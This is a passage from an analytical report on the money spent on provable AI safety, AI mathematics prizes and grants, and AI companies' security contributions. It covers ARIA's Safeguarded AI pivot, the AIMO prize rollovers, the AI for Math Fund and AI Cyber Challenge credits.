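That leaves £5.8 million for the theory teams, the nine application teams, the social and institutional work and any running costs charged to the programme. The three Oxford grants account for £1 million of it. Even if the rest all went to the other 19 theory teams and the nine application teams, they would average about £170,000 each. That is possible but looks low compared with the Oxford awards, so ARIA has probably either awarded less than some of its calls announced or found money beyond the £59 million.

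### How ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

ARIA planned to give the whole £18 million to one new organisation. In April 2025 it offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The programme, which Ammann now directs, opened the main competition to those teams and anyone else on 25 June, with a 1 October deadline. The winner would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

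ARIA required the winner to be a non-profit based in the UK. Companies could not apply for themselves and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA didn't expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. Both could, however, set up an affiliated non-profit. Applicants also had to show that other funders had promised at least £3.6 million on condition that ARIA awarded its grant. Proposals could run to 50 pages, with up to 10 on the technical plan and up to 40 on the organisation's board, legal form, security and plans for resisting commercial pressure.

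Dalrymple described what happened next in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025. With the deadline close, he told Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select nobody. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was an option. He agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him. The interview came out 11 days after ARIA had planned to tell applicants the result.

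His reason was that the work no longer needed a dedicated team. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to soon have many of the abilities that ARIA was about to fund.

For software, the evidence since then supports him. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to a technology society published in SoTA Letters, describes how a team at the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proving theorems, to rewrite zlib, a very widely used compression library. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data. CryptoProver's work on Signal's library also supports him. But ARIA had planned the award when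 the programme was still about physical systems, where the case is weaker because proofs about neural controllers still work only for fairly small systems.

Better models also can't replace the organisation ARIA wanted to create. Under the 2025 schedule, the winner would have taken over maintaining the programme's software in August or September 2027. Without that handover, the software had no planned maintainer, and Ammann now lists its maintenance, documentation and governance after the programme among the questions still to settle.

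Stopping early saved ARIA from paying £18 million for work it expected to get almost free. ARIA had paid teams from the first phase to write their proposals, but any other applicants who had begun a long proposal and started looking for £3.6 million in matching funds had done so at their own expense. A prize sponsor that cancelled after teams had spent a year building entries would do far more damage to the teams and to its chances of attracting entrants again.

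### From gatekeepers to cyber defence

ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling and widened what the tools should cover. The original target was assurance for controllers of physical systems. Dalrymple's new list included software, hardware and systems made of many AI agents. Ammann's 2026 plan describes a shared proof database in which many agents can work at once. An agent could add a theorem only by supplying a proof that passes the checker, so every stored theorem would be true as long as the checker and its axioms were sound. The database would also keep failed attempts, so later agents could see what others had tried.

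The plan's second problem was political. A gatekeeper reduces the danger from advanced AI only if developers agree not to release powerful systems by other routes. Ammann writes in the 2026 plan that timely international consensus on this has become "less likely", so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

The same change ended the second phase of physical applications. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. According to the page for Ammann's programme, this depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available. AI progress had proved that hypothesis false. The nine existing projects could finish, and ARIA said it was considering extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

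Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA, became ARIA's chief executive. Ammann and Dalrymple both cite HACMS as the precedent for the new direction.

This shift matters when citing the £59 million as funding for provable AI safety. The original programme tried to limit what powerful AI could do. Its main application work now uses AI to protect software, largely from attackers who also have AI. That work is valuable and much more likely to succeed by 2027 than the original plan.

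### The cybersecurity call

On 20 May 2026 the programme opened the £20 million call, the closest ARIA has come to running a provable safety challenge. Ammann argues in the SoTA letter that finding and patching bugs is a losing strategy. AI helps attackers and defenders find flaws about equally well, but defenders then have to install each fix on old systems that can't easily be switched off. A proof could rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

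Ammann's call offered about £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each of three to six blue teams, which build security software and prove its key properties. One red team would receive about £2 million to £3 million to attack what they built. The same organisation could not do both jobs. If every award fell inside those ranges, the number of blue teams the budget could cover would lie between

$$\frac{20 - 3}{3.5} \approx 4.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20 - 2}{2.5} = 7.2,$$

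which means four full awards at the most expensive end and seven at the cheapest.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. The blue teams spend six weeks building a component and verifying it against a stated specification and threat model, while the red team watches. The red team then spends a week trying to break each system and hands over a report with reproducible evidence of any successful attack. In the last week, the blue teams study the report and agree on their next target with ARIA. This lets ARIA raise the difficulty each cycle as AI improves, instead of predicting in 2026 what will be hard in late 2027.

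The 65 weeks from the planned start on 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027 allow eight cycles at most. ARIA also wants breaks for a workshop and a final showcase, so seven is more likely. ARIA expects each team to have two to four people and to budget an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. At that rate, computing for seven cycles would cost £1.4 million, or 40% to 56% of a team's grant. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, computing came to 4% of the prize money. If ARIA's estimate is right, a sponsor of AI-written proofs should expect computing to be one of its main costs.

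The red team has a week, while its predecessors on HACMS had six weeks to attack the rebuilt quadcopter. Watching the blue teams work will partly make up for this. But ARIA planned for three to five blue teams at once, and each additional team leaves less of the week for the others.

Blue teams can propose their own targets. Ammann is looking for software that guards an important boundary and protects many systems behind it. The suggested areas are critical infrastructure, widely used software such as browsers and operating systems, the servers that run AI models, and proof checkers. Proof checkers are on the list because AI systems searching for proofs will also find any flaw that lets a false proof through.

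One example in the call uses WireGuard, which connects devices through encrypted tunnels. The team would verify the control software that decides which devices may reach which others and distributes the keys. It would have to prove that only authorised devices can find and reach a given machine, and that this stays true when an administrator adds a device, changes a key or withdraws access. The team could assume that the tunnels work and that the service issuing identities is trustworthy. An attacker who fraudulently obtained an identity from that service could therefore get in even if the proof were correct.

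Another example is SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote server. A team could start with code that reads incoming messages and checks who is logging in. It could then add code that carries several sessions over one connection, and eventually build a complete replacement server. Each stage would be useful even if the team never reached the next.

All specifications and proofs must be public, so outsiders can check what each team has proved. Teams keep ownership of the software, but if they have taken no steps to sell or deploy it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. More than half of the cost and staff time should normally be in the UK, which makes the pool of teams narrower than in DARPA's competitions.

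Even so, the call isn't a grand challenge, because it has no common goal, ranking or prize money. Blue teams receive research grants, and the red team has a service contract with payments tied to the cycles. ARIA judges each project on many criteria, including the specification, the threat model, the red team's findings and the chances of adoption. A conditional prize would need a much simpler test. ARIA could adapt its current format to provide one, for example by paying a bonus for any component that meets a fixed specification and withstands several rounds of attack.

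ARIA is planning a prize competition, but in a different programme from Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes an arena for open competitions between AI systems that must coordinate with one another, with a "multi-million pound prize pool". ARIA's *Funding*, a list of current calls, gives the whole programme's budget as £49.8 million. Innovate UK Business Connect reports that ARIA expects to pay one partner about £10 million over three years for the arena, starting with a 12-month contract. If that money is separate from the prizes, running the arena may well cost more than the prize pool. The programme also funds research into provable guarantees, but the competitions test what AI systems can do.

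### Who got the money, and what is left

By October 2026 Ammann's programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than the three to six blue teams it had planned. The projects range from software that confines AI agents to protection for code on millions of Android devices. The agent project is the closest to what most people would call AI safety, because a verified barrier could limit what an agent does even if nobody can prove anything about the model inside. The programme page doesn't list the funding for each project.

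Eight projects is a surprisingly high number for this budget, because eight blue teams at the minimum of £2.5 million each would cost £20 million and leave nothing for the red team. The figures fit if the eight include the red team, since seven blue teams at £2.5 million each and a red team at £2 million would cost £19.5 million. Otherwise ARIA must have made smaller awards than it advertised or increased the budget.

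ARIA is nevertheless still inviting blue teams to apply. Innovate UK Business Connect lists a round that opened on 4 September 2026 and closed on 31 October, offering the same £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with decisions due on 30 November. In early December Ammann's programme had yet to set dates for the next round. It expects to fund only a small number of projects this way and may make no awards in a given round. Even on the lowest estimate of what the first eight awards cost, only £0.5 million of the original £20 million remains. That is too little for another team at the advertised rate, so any further full award would probably need other money.

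In May 2026, Ammann wrote that tooling was fully funded and that part of the applications budget had yet to be allocated. She did not say how much, and she left open whether ARIA would run another applications call in 2027. A new team that started in January 2027 would have time for at most five full cycles, and one that started in June would have time for three.

By the end of 2027 the programme should have several pieces of security software with public proofs and a record of how each held up under repeated attack. It should also have an open-source toolkit, although the theory behind it may be running late. Under the 2025 schedule, the theorists were due to hand over a full specification in September 2026, and 15 of their 22 projects were still active that August. The programme will probably not have the products for power grids and other physical systems that it once promised for the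 end of 2027. It will also be too early to judge adoption, which Ammann calls the ultimate test, because teams have until late 2028 to start deploying their software before ARIA can step in.

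## What philanthropy has paid for AI mathematics: prizes and grants

Philanthropists have paid for a public competition with a fixed target, which ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has not done, but the competition is in mathematics. Most of the money comes from XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm, and its founder, Alex Gerko, who have backed $10 million in prizes, a $31.5 million grant fund and a $10 million gift for the proof assistant Lean and its library. The prizes and grants went to the same field in the same years, which makes the two easier to compare. Sums below are in US dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

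### How the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize works

XTX Markets announced the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO) in November 2023. It is named after the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians write full proofs for six hard problems, worth seven points each. XTX set aside $5 million for the first openly shared AI model to reach gold-medal level and $5 million for progress prizes.

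On the Lean community's forum, Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, pointed out that the new prize was "informal-to-informal", meaning that both the problems and the solutions would be in ordinary mathematical prose. An older challenge had asked for proofs that a computer could check. XTX therefore gave up automatic judging by a proof assistant, and experts have to grade any proofs submitted for the $5 million.

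In the progress rounds, the organisers avoid the cost of grading by asking only for the answer. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, describes the rules from an entrant's point of view. The answer to each of the 50 problems is a whole number from 0 to 99,999, so a computer can mark it instantly and a guess is almost certain to be wrong. Entries run on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, with one graphics processor (GPU), no internet services and a five-hour limit. These limits allow about six minutes per problem and rule out the largest models.

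The organisers also need new problems for each round, because a model may have seen any published problem in training. *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (Rute, 2024) reports that they wrote 100 problems at national olympiad level for the 2025 round. The 2026 round moved up to IMO level.

### The same prize money in several headlines

Each round has guaranteed prizes for the highest-ranked teams and a much larger prize for a team that gets at least 47 of the 50 problems right. If no team does, the larger prize rolls over to the next round.

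The published figures are enough to reconstruct the split. XTX Markets gave the fund for the 2024 round as $1.048 million, and the winning team, Numina, took home $131,072, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. Both are powers of two, or very nearly. Suppose that the fund was exactly $2^{20}$ dollars and that the top five teams received prizes, each half the size of the one above:

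$$131{,}072 + 65{,}536 + 32{,}768 + 16{,}384 + 8{,}192 = 253{,}952$$

$$1{,}048{,}576 - 253{,}952 = 794{,}624$$

Twice the unclaimed $794,624 is $1,589,248. Deleted User 968128 (2025), in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, quoted exactly that sum on the Lean forum as the 2026 reward for a score of 47. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so XTX must have carried over the unclaimed money and added the same amount again.

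The 2025 round fits the pattern too. The winning team, from the chip maker Nvidia, received $262,144, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*. If each place down to fifth gets half the prize above it, the guaranteed prizes total $507,904. Adding the conditional $1,589,248 gives a pool of $2,097,152, exactly twice the 2024 fund. The figure for the 2026 pool comes from Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the website of a spin-off contest, and the best scores come from Nitarach.

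| Round | Pool | Guaranteed and side prizes | Conditional prize for 47 out of 50 | Part of the pool carried over | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.05 million | $0.25 million | $0.79 million | none | 29 |
| 2025 | $2.10 million | $0.51 million | $1.59 million | $0.79 million | 34 |
| 2026 | $2.2 million | about $0.6 million | $1.59 million | $1.59 million | 46 on the leaderboard in April |

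The three pools add up to about $5.35 million, but much of that is the same money announced again. Leaving out the rollovers, XTX put about $3.0 million into the three rounds:

$$1.05 + (2.10 - 0.79) + (2.2 - 1.59) \approx 3.0$$

A sponsor can therefore keep a seven-figure prize in the news for years at modest cost, as long as nobody wins it. The number of entrants also rose as the prize pool grew, from 1,161 teams in the 2024 round to more than 4,000 in the 2026 round. For planning, team counts are a better measure than sign-ups, because the 2024 round had 16,104 registrations but only 1,401 participants.

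### Whether anyone reached 47 in 2026

Nitarach's figure of 46 is the top score on the leaderboard in April 2026, one short of the score needed for the conditional prize. It may not be the final result, because the organisers also had a private set of problems. I searched for the official final ranking but didn't find it.

The best clue to how much was awarded is NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an invitation to a July event at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. It puts that year's prizes at more than $2.5 million, although the pool was only $2.2 million. If no team reached 47, only about $0.6 million of the pool was payable. The invitation also mentions a MathCorpus Prize and a ProofPilot Prize, both won by Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University. If those came from outside the $2.2 million, they could account for the $0.3 million difference.

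As for the $1.59 million, either a team did reach 47 in the final ranking, or the institute wrote "awarded" when it meant "offered". The second seems more likely. A $1.59 million win would have been by far the largest payout in the competition's history, yet the invitation introduces the person who wrote the third-best solution without mentioning that anyone had won that prize. Until the organisers name a winner, it is safest to treat the conditional prize as announced and the $0.6 million as awarded.

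On that basis, AIMO has awarded about $1.4 million in three rounds, or 14% of the original $10 million headline figure. If the institute's figure is literally correct, the total awarded is about $3.3 million. Most of the unawarded money is the $5 million prize for a gold medal.

### Open models at gold-medal level

An openly shared system has now won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) itself. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's official entry at IMO 2026, which scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold cutoff. IMO graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Nvidia released the trained models, training data, code and submitted proofs.

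The system writes its proofs in prose and doesn't use a proof assistant. For each problem, three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model write 384 attempts. Two of the versions each judge every attempt eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 verdicts are perfect. If none passes, the models use the judges' criticisms to revise the most promising attempts, for up to eight rounds in all. Nvidia's run used about 4,800 GPU-hours, but the six proofs it submitted had all appeared within the first 1,464.

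Other open models may have reached the same level far more cheaply. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a test by a company that makes a coding agent, reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash also scored 30, in a winning run that cost $0.12. But Cline kept the best of several attempts at each problem, and AI models did the grading. Nvidia's results suggest that such graders are too generous. Two separate panels of AI judges each gave its proofs about 32 points, two more than the human graders did, because both panels gave too much credit to the same two flawed proofs. The same error would leave DeepSeek on 28, just short of gold. Kimi K3, another open model in Cline's test, scored 35 and would still reach gold after the same correction.

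Two searches found no report that anyone has claimed the $5 million prize, and there are at least two possible obstacles to claiming it. XTX's launch terms required the model to reach gold level in a competition approved by AIMO, and it isn't clear that the IMO itself counts. The organisers may also have a stricter idea of openness than Nvidia or DeepSeek. In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a new contest with six IMO-style problems and expert grading of proofs. It is open only to systems built on three "fully open" families of models, whose developers publish their training data and methods as well as the finished model. The format is so close to the IMO's that the contest looks like a trial run for the $5 million prize. If the same rule applies to that prize, DeepSeek's models would not qualify, and Nvidia's might not either, since their training data includes proofs written by a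 DeepSeek model.

The wording of the 2023 announcement left open what entrants must publish and whether they may build on someone else's model, and $5 million now depends on the answers. A provable safety challenge would need to settle both questions in its rules.

### What the prize added

General-purpose models account for most of the improvement in scores. In 2025 the winning team solved 34 of the 50 problems, but an evaluation by OpenAI and AIMO found that commercial models could solve all 50 with enough computing time. The competition was therefore never at the frontier of AI mathematics. At best, it improved what people could do with open models on modest hardware.

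Nitarach's study suggests that even there the competitors' own ideas mattered less than their choice of model. His system used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. It attempted each problem eight times and took a vote on the answer. Without any further training, it averaged 39.3 out of 50, which would have beaten the 2025 winner even though the problems were harder. He then tried more than 20 changes, mostly to the model's instructions, and none reliably helped. Mixing four problem-solving strategies produced scores of 38 to 40. Switching to a smaller model from the same family cut the average to 31.0.

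The gap between models was about eight points, roughly four times the effect of changing the prompts, which Nitarach puts at about two points either way. The smaller model's average comes from only three runs, which scored 28, 30 and 35, so the gap may be a few points smaller or larger. Nitarach also tested only his own ideas, and teams that trained models or found better ways of choosing between answers may have gained more.

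His explanation of why varied prompts failed is less convincing than the result. If all the attempts tend to make the same mistakes, extra votes add little. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors, $N$ attempts are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.3$, for instance, eight attempts count as 2.6. Varied prompts were supposed to reduce $\rho$. Nitarach estimated it separately for 19 cases in which some attempts were right and others wrong, found a negative value every time, and concluded that there was nothing left to reduce. But his estimator, with $v$ correct attempts out of $N$ and $\hat p = v/N$, simplifies to

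$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)} = -\frac{1}{N-1},$$

which doesn't depend on $v$ at all. Eight attempts always give −0.143 and three always give −0.5, and both values appear in his results. The estimates therefore say nothing about whether the errors were correlated. The scores are unaffected, and they still show no benefit from varied prompts.

Luck also affected the ranking. Nitarach submitted the identical system 21 times and got anything from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If the scores follow a normal curve, the chance that a single run reaches 46 is about

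$$P\!\left(Z \ge \frac{46 - 39.3}{1.7}\right) \approx 0.00004,$$

or 1 in 25,000. But more than 4,000 teams were competing, and each could submit once a day. If they had all submitted Nitarach's system ten times, one or two of the 40,000 runs would have scored 46 by chance. The normal curve is unreliable so far from the average, and the leaders probably did improve on his system. Even so, a top score of 46 is weak evidence of how much they improved it. Organisers could reduce the problem by running each finalist several times: averaging four runs would halve the standard deviation, at four times the computing cost.

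The organisers' analysis found that with 20 attempts at each problem, gpt-oss-120b gets at least one correct answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems. With 100 attempts, it does so on about 49. So when the vote chose a wrong answer, the model had often found the right one in another attempt. A proof assistant would remove this loss, because a team could keep generating proofs until one passed. The number of attempts would then matter much more, so a proof competition without a limit on computing would favour whoever could afford the most attempts.

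AIMO's clearest lasting contribution is the work that winners published and went on to use. Nvidia used data and techniques from its 2025 entry to train one of its openly released models. Ivan Moshkov, Wei Du and Igor Gitman, who co-wrote the paper on that entry, also worked on the system that won gold at the IMO a year later. The prize money can hardly have mattered to a company of Nvidia's size, and the team directed it to charity. The competition gave the researchers a deadline, unseen problems and a public ranking, though Nvidia would probably have worked on mathematical reasoning anyway.

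### A contest to tell sound reasoning from shortcuts

Marking only the final answer takes little work, but a model can get the right number by a method that would fail on a slightly different problem. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a separate contest run in 2026, tests whether researchers can detect this through interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system as it produces an output. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest's design.

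The organisers take a problem $X$ that a model $M$ has solved and a type of change $\Delta$, such as new numbers. An entry has to predict how the model will do on the changed versions:

$$S(X, M, \Delta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M \text{ fails on most versions of } X \text{ changed by } \Delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one sample problem, the solver gets the lengths of a triangle's three sides and has to find the length of a segment inside it. The organisers have written the solution as a short program, so they can change the side lengths and compute the new answer automatically. A model that has worked out the geometry should also solve the new version, but one that relied on a pattern in the original numbers may not. Entrants can examine the model's weights and internal activity as well as its outputs.

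Two simple methods already do better than a coin toss. A classifier that reads the model's internal activity was right up to 58% of the time in early tests, and one based on the model's confidence as it reasons reached 69%. Neither is close to a guarantee, but the contest doesn't require one. It rewards better evidence about whether a model is reliable. A sponsor might want such evidence for general AI models as long as nobody can state what to prove about them.

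The test set is small for ranking the entries. The plan was for 30 private problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. For an entry that is right 70% of the time, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{240}} \approx 3\%,$$

so its measured accuracy could easily be off by six percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same 30 problems recur with each model.

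This contest relies almost entirely on in-kind support. Teams could apply for up to 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 processors, which would be worth $30,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The Fields Model Initiative, which provides the computing, offered access to as many as 128 processors at once. The cash prize was to be $500 for the best entry in each of two tracks, one for models of any size and one for small models, but in May 2026 the organisers were still waiting for a sponsor to confirm it.

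Štefánik and colleagues expected 20 to 40 good entries. If every team had received the maximum, the computing would have been worth $0.6 million to $1.2 million at the same assumed price. Dividing the support this way was reasonable, because a university group can't study a model with more than 100 billion parameters without expensive hardware, however large the prize. Entries closed on 25 October, and the organisers scheduled the results workshop for 11 December 2026.

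### The AI for Math Fund

XTX Markets is also the founding donor of the AI for Math Fund, which pays for research in advance. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that designs and runs funds for donors, manages it. The fund opened in December 2024 with $9.2 million and had grown to $18 million when it chose its first 29 projects in 2025. Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) then announced another $13.5 million, bringing the total to $31.5 million.

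Each total includes the one before, so adding all three would give $58.7 million, nearly twice the real sum. The latest announcement is dated 5 March 2025 but must be from March 2026, because it invites applications until 30 March 2026 and reviews the 2025 winners. The printed date would wrongly imply that the fund had $31.5 million before it made any grants.

If the whole $18 million went to the 29 projects, they received an average of about $620,000. For the 2026 round, Renaissance Philanthropy set aside $13.5 million, of which $10.5 million was for grants of $100,000 to $1 million, each lasting one to two years. At the earlier average, the $10.5 million would pay for about 17 projects. The other $3 million was for small grants and for building up the field. The fund's page, *AI for Math Fund*, lists seed grants of up to $100,000 and payments of $20,000 to $30,000 for students to spend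 ten weeks with a funded team. The fund planned to choose the main winners in August 2026, so this report counts the $13.5 million as announced, not awarded.

The fund mostly supports work that no university or company would do alone, and it requires everything it pays for to be openly available. Some projects turn research papers into proofs a computer can check. Others study the structure of proofs or connect Lean to tools mathematicians already use, such as the algebra program Macaulay2 and LMFDB, a large database of objects in number theory.

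Little of this money appears to go directly to verified software. None of the projects that Renaissance Philanthropy highlights from 2025, and none of the fund's seed grant categories, are about proving programs correct. Finding the exact share would require checking all 29 projects. The indirect benefit could be considerable, since an AI system that gets better at proofs in Lean can apply that skill to software. But a team that wanted to verify a parser or an operating system would have to present its work as a tool for mathematicians.

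Grants have paid researchers far more than prizes have. The fund has awarded $18 million of its $31.5 million, or 57%, while AIMO has probably awarded about 14% of its $10 million. Most of AIMO's money was conditional, so the low share doesn't mean the prize failed. It is harder to tell whether the grants bought better research, because projects can last up to two years and may still be running.

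Even the whole fund is small compared with government spending on proofs. Its announced total is about half of what DARPA budgeted for the first three years of HACMS.

### Gerko's gift for Lean and its library

In 2025 Gerko donated $10 million to two projects that support Lean. Renaissance Philanthropy treats the gift as separate from the AI for Math Fund. Part of it went to the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Mathlib, the largest library of computer-checked mathematics. Volunteers write and review the library's contents but cannot keep up with the new material, so the initiative hires professional reviewers and builds software to speed up their work. The rest went to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, for an interface that lets mathematicians combine formal proofs with ordinary language.

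For a provable safety challenge, this may be the most useful money XTX or its founder has given. Any competition that accepted proofs in Lean would depend on the software and could use it for free. Entrants could also cite thousands of theorems from Mathlib instead of proving them again. But Mathlib contains mathematics, and proofs about software also need precise descriptions of programming languages, memory and network protocols, much like the trusted facts that CryptoProver started from. A sponsor would probably have to pay for this groundwork, and a shared library of these descriptions would be a good use of a grant because every team could build on it.

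### Cash prizes for AI safety

Philanthropic prizes for AI safety have been much smaller. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, ran a competition called SafeBench for new ways to measure the risks from AI. In 2025 it awarded the full $250,000 in three first prizes of $50,000 each and five second prizes of $20,000 each.

One first prize went to Cybench, which tests whether AI agents can solve problems from professional hacking competitions. Another went to AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Several AI companies later reported Cybench results for their new models, so at least one winner was useful beyond the contest. The prizes were guaranteed, and none required a safe system, let alone a proof that a system was safe. The total prize money was slightly less than the $262,144 that Nvidia's team won in 2025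 for answering 34 mathematics problems.

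## What AI companies have contributed

AI companies have committed far more to software security than philanthropists have to AI mathematics, but almost all of it is credit for using their own models. They have also given some cash to open-source foundations and to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. None appears to have provided prize money for a challenge about proofs. Sums below are in US dollars unless marked otherwise and are not adjusted for inflation.

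### Who gave what to the AI Cyber Challenge

Axios reported that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave competitors more than $1 million in credits. For three of the four, DARPA's own figures come to little more than half of that. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 for the final, or $50,000 for each of the seven teams, after giving $5,000 to every team in the semifinal. The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition* counts 39 semifinal teams, and Zhang and colleagues count 42. Each company's total was therefore between

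$$350{,}000 + 39 \times 5{,}000 = 545{,}000 \quad \text{and} \quad 350{,}000 + 42 \times 5{,}000 = 560{,}000.$$

The higher figure has two likely origins. The three gifts of $350,000 add up to $1.05 million, so someone may have mistaken the joint total for each company's share. Or the figure may come from Google's *Supporting competitors for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, which in 2024 offered each qualifying team $5,000 in cloud credits, "up to $1 million in total". Google would have given the full $1 million only if 200 teams had qualified.

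Microsoft's contribution is harder to assess. An earlier DARPA announcement includes it among the companies that gave $5,000 per semifinal team. For the final, DARPA mentions only Microsoft's expertise, but the finalists ran their systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's technical report (Kim, Han et al., 2025), lists $100,000 of Azure computing for development and another $175,000 over the three practice rounds and the final. If every finalist had the same, the total would be $1.9 million. If Microsoft had donated it, the $1 million claim would be true of Microsoft alone. But DARPA doesn't thank the company for such a gift, so DARPA more likely bought the computing, which would make Microsoft a supplier.

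Kim and colleagues explain that the three companies donated $150,000 in credits per team for building and testing the systems before the final. This is why the credits exceed the $50,000 model budget that each finalist had for the final itself. Teams could spend more than the donated credits at their own expense. The rounds had separate model budgets of $10,000, $10,000, $30,000 and $50,000. Even if the companies also donated these budgets, which would add $700,000 for seven teams, they would have given less than $0.8 million each on average.

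In the final, the seven teams spent about $78,800 on models, or 23% of what they were allowed. About $55,000 went to Anthropic, $20,000 to OpenAI and less than $5,000 to Google, although all three companies had given the same amount. The winning team had planned to spend $20,000 with OpenAI but spent only $6,600. An organiser should therefore value credits that work with only one supplier at less than their face value. Nobody seems to have published how much of the $1.05 million in development credits the teams used.

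Teams that spent more on models finished higher, except that Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain were out of order. More credits would not necessarily have produced better results, because several systems probably crashed, which stopped their spending and scoring at the same time.

The companies' most useful help may have been higher limits on how fast teams could use their models, rather than credits. Anthropic normally capped a customer at 200,000 input tokens a minute (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), which was too little for systems working on up to eight challenges at once. The organisers negotiated limits more than four times higher. Without them, a team could have had plenty of credit left but been unable to use it fast enough.

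The three companies' credits add up to about $1.65 million, less than 6% of DARPA's prize money. Anthropic said on AIxCC's *Anthropic* page that it joined because language models would let people find vulnerabilities in ways never possible before. The arrangement also suited companies that sell such models. Zhang and colleagues found that teams had little incentive to invest in open models. Two teams trained their own versions, and only one used them in the final.

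### Companies as competitors

Some companies contributed by entering the AI Cyber Challenge. The winner, Team Atlanta, combined three universities with Samsung Research, and nobody has estimated the value of the Samsung engineers' time. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, is a small security company, so the $6 million it won over the whole competition was significant income. Trail of Bits (2025) now offers a version of its system that runs on a laptop, which is also good advertising for its security services.

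Nvidia's team gave its 2025 olympiad prize to charity. Igor Gitman, one of its seven members, gave another reason for entering when he told Nvidia's blog that the competition let them find out how well their models handled other people's problems. The result supports him, since the team's score on the public problems had stopped improving in the last days and its system moved to the top only on the hidden problems.

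OpenAI had even less to gain in cash, since it ran an unreleased model on problems from the same round outside the ranking. In both cases, the organisers had independent marking and hard problems that the models had certainly not seen, which an AI company can't easily produce for itself. A proof competition could offer the same, and it might well attract company teams without a large prize.

### Cash, credits and investment since 2025

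The table lists the main commitments that companies have made to outside security and alignment work. All date from 2026.

| Giver | Sum | Form | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | $12.5 million | Cash | Open-source security | Announced |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million | Cash | Independent alignment research | Announced |
| Anthropic | $4 million | Cash | Open-source security | $1.5 million paid, the rest announced |
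| Anthropic | $1.5 million over two years | Cash | Python Software Foundation, mainly security | Announced |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support | Cyber defenders with small budgets | Announced |
| Anthropic | Up to $100 million | Credits | Securing critical software | Announced |
| Anthropic | $35 million | Credits | Open-source security | Announced |
| OpenAI | $10 million | Credits | Finding and fixing vulnerabilities | Partly awarded |

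The cash adds up to $25.5 million, but $2.5 million of that may be counted twice. Linux Foundation (2026) announced the $12.5 million in March and named seven donors, which represent five companies because GitHub belongs to Microsoft and Google DeepMind to Google. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, put its own share at $2.5 million, a fifth of the total. In April, Anthropic promised $4 million in donations in *Project Glasswing*. According to Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of it was for the same two security initiatives that manage the March money. Since that is also a fifth of the March total and goes to the same recipients, Anthropic may have announced its March share again, which would reduce the cash total to $23 million. The Apache Software Foundation confirms that it received the other $1.5 million of the April money. *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the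 Python Software Foundation* (Willison, 2026) reports the separate gift to that foundation.

Credits and subsidised access come to $1.145 billion, 45 to 50 times the cash. Most of that comes from one programme, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which the company wants defenders to use up within six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes it as "credits, access and training rather than cash". "Subsidised" could also mean that recipients pay part of the price, so some of the $1 billion may be a discount on a sale. Even without Daybreak, credits and access are nearly six times the cash.

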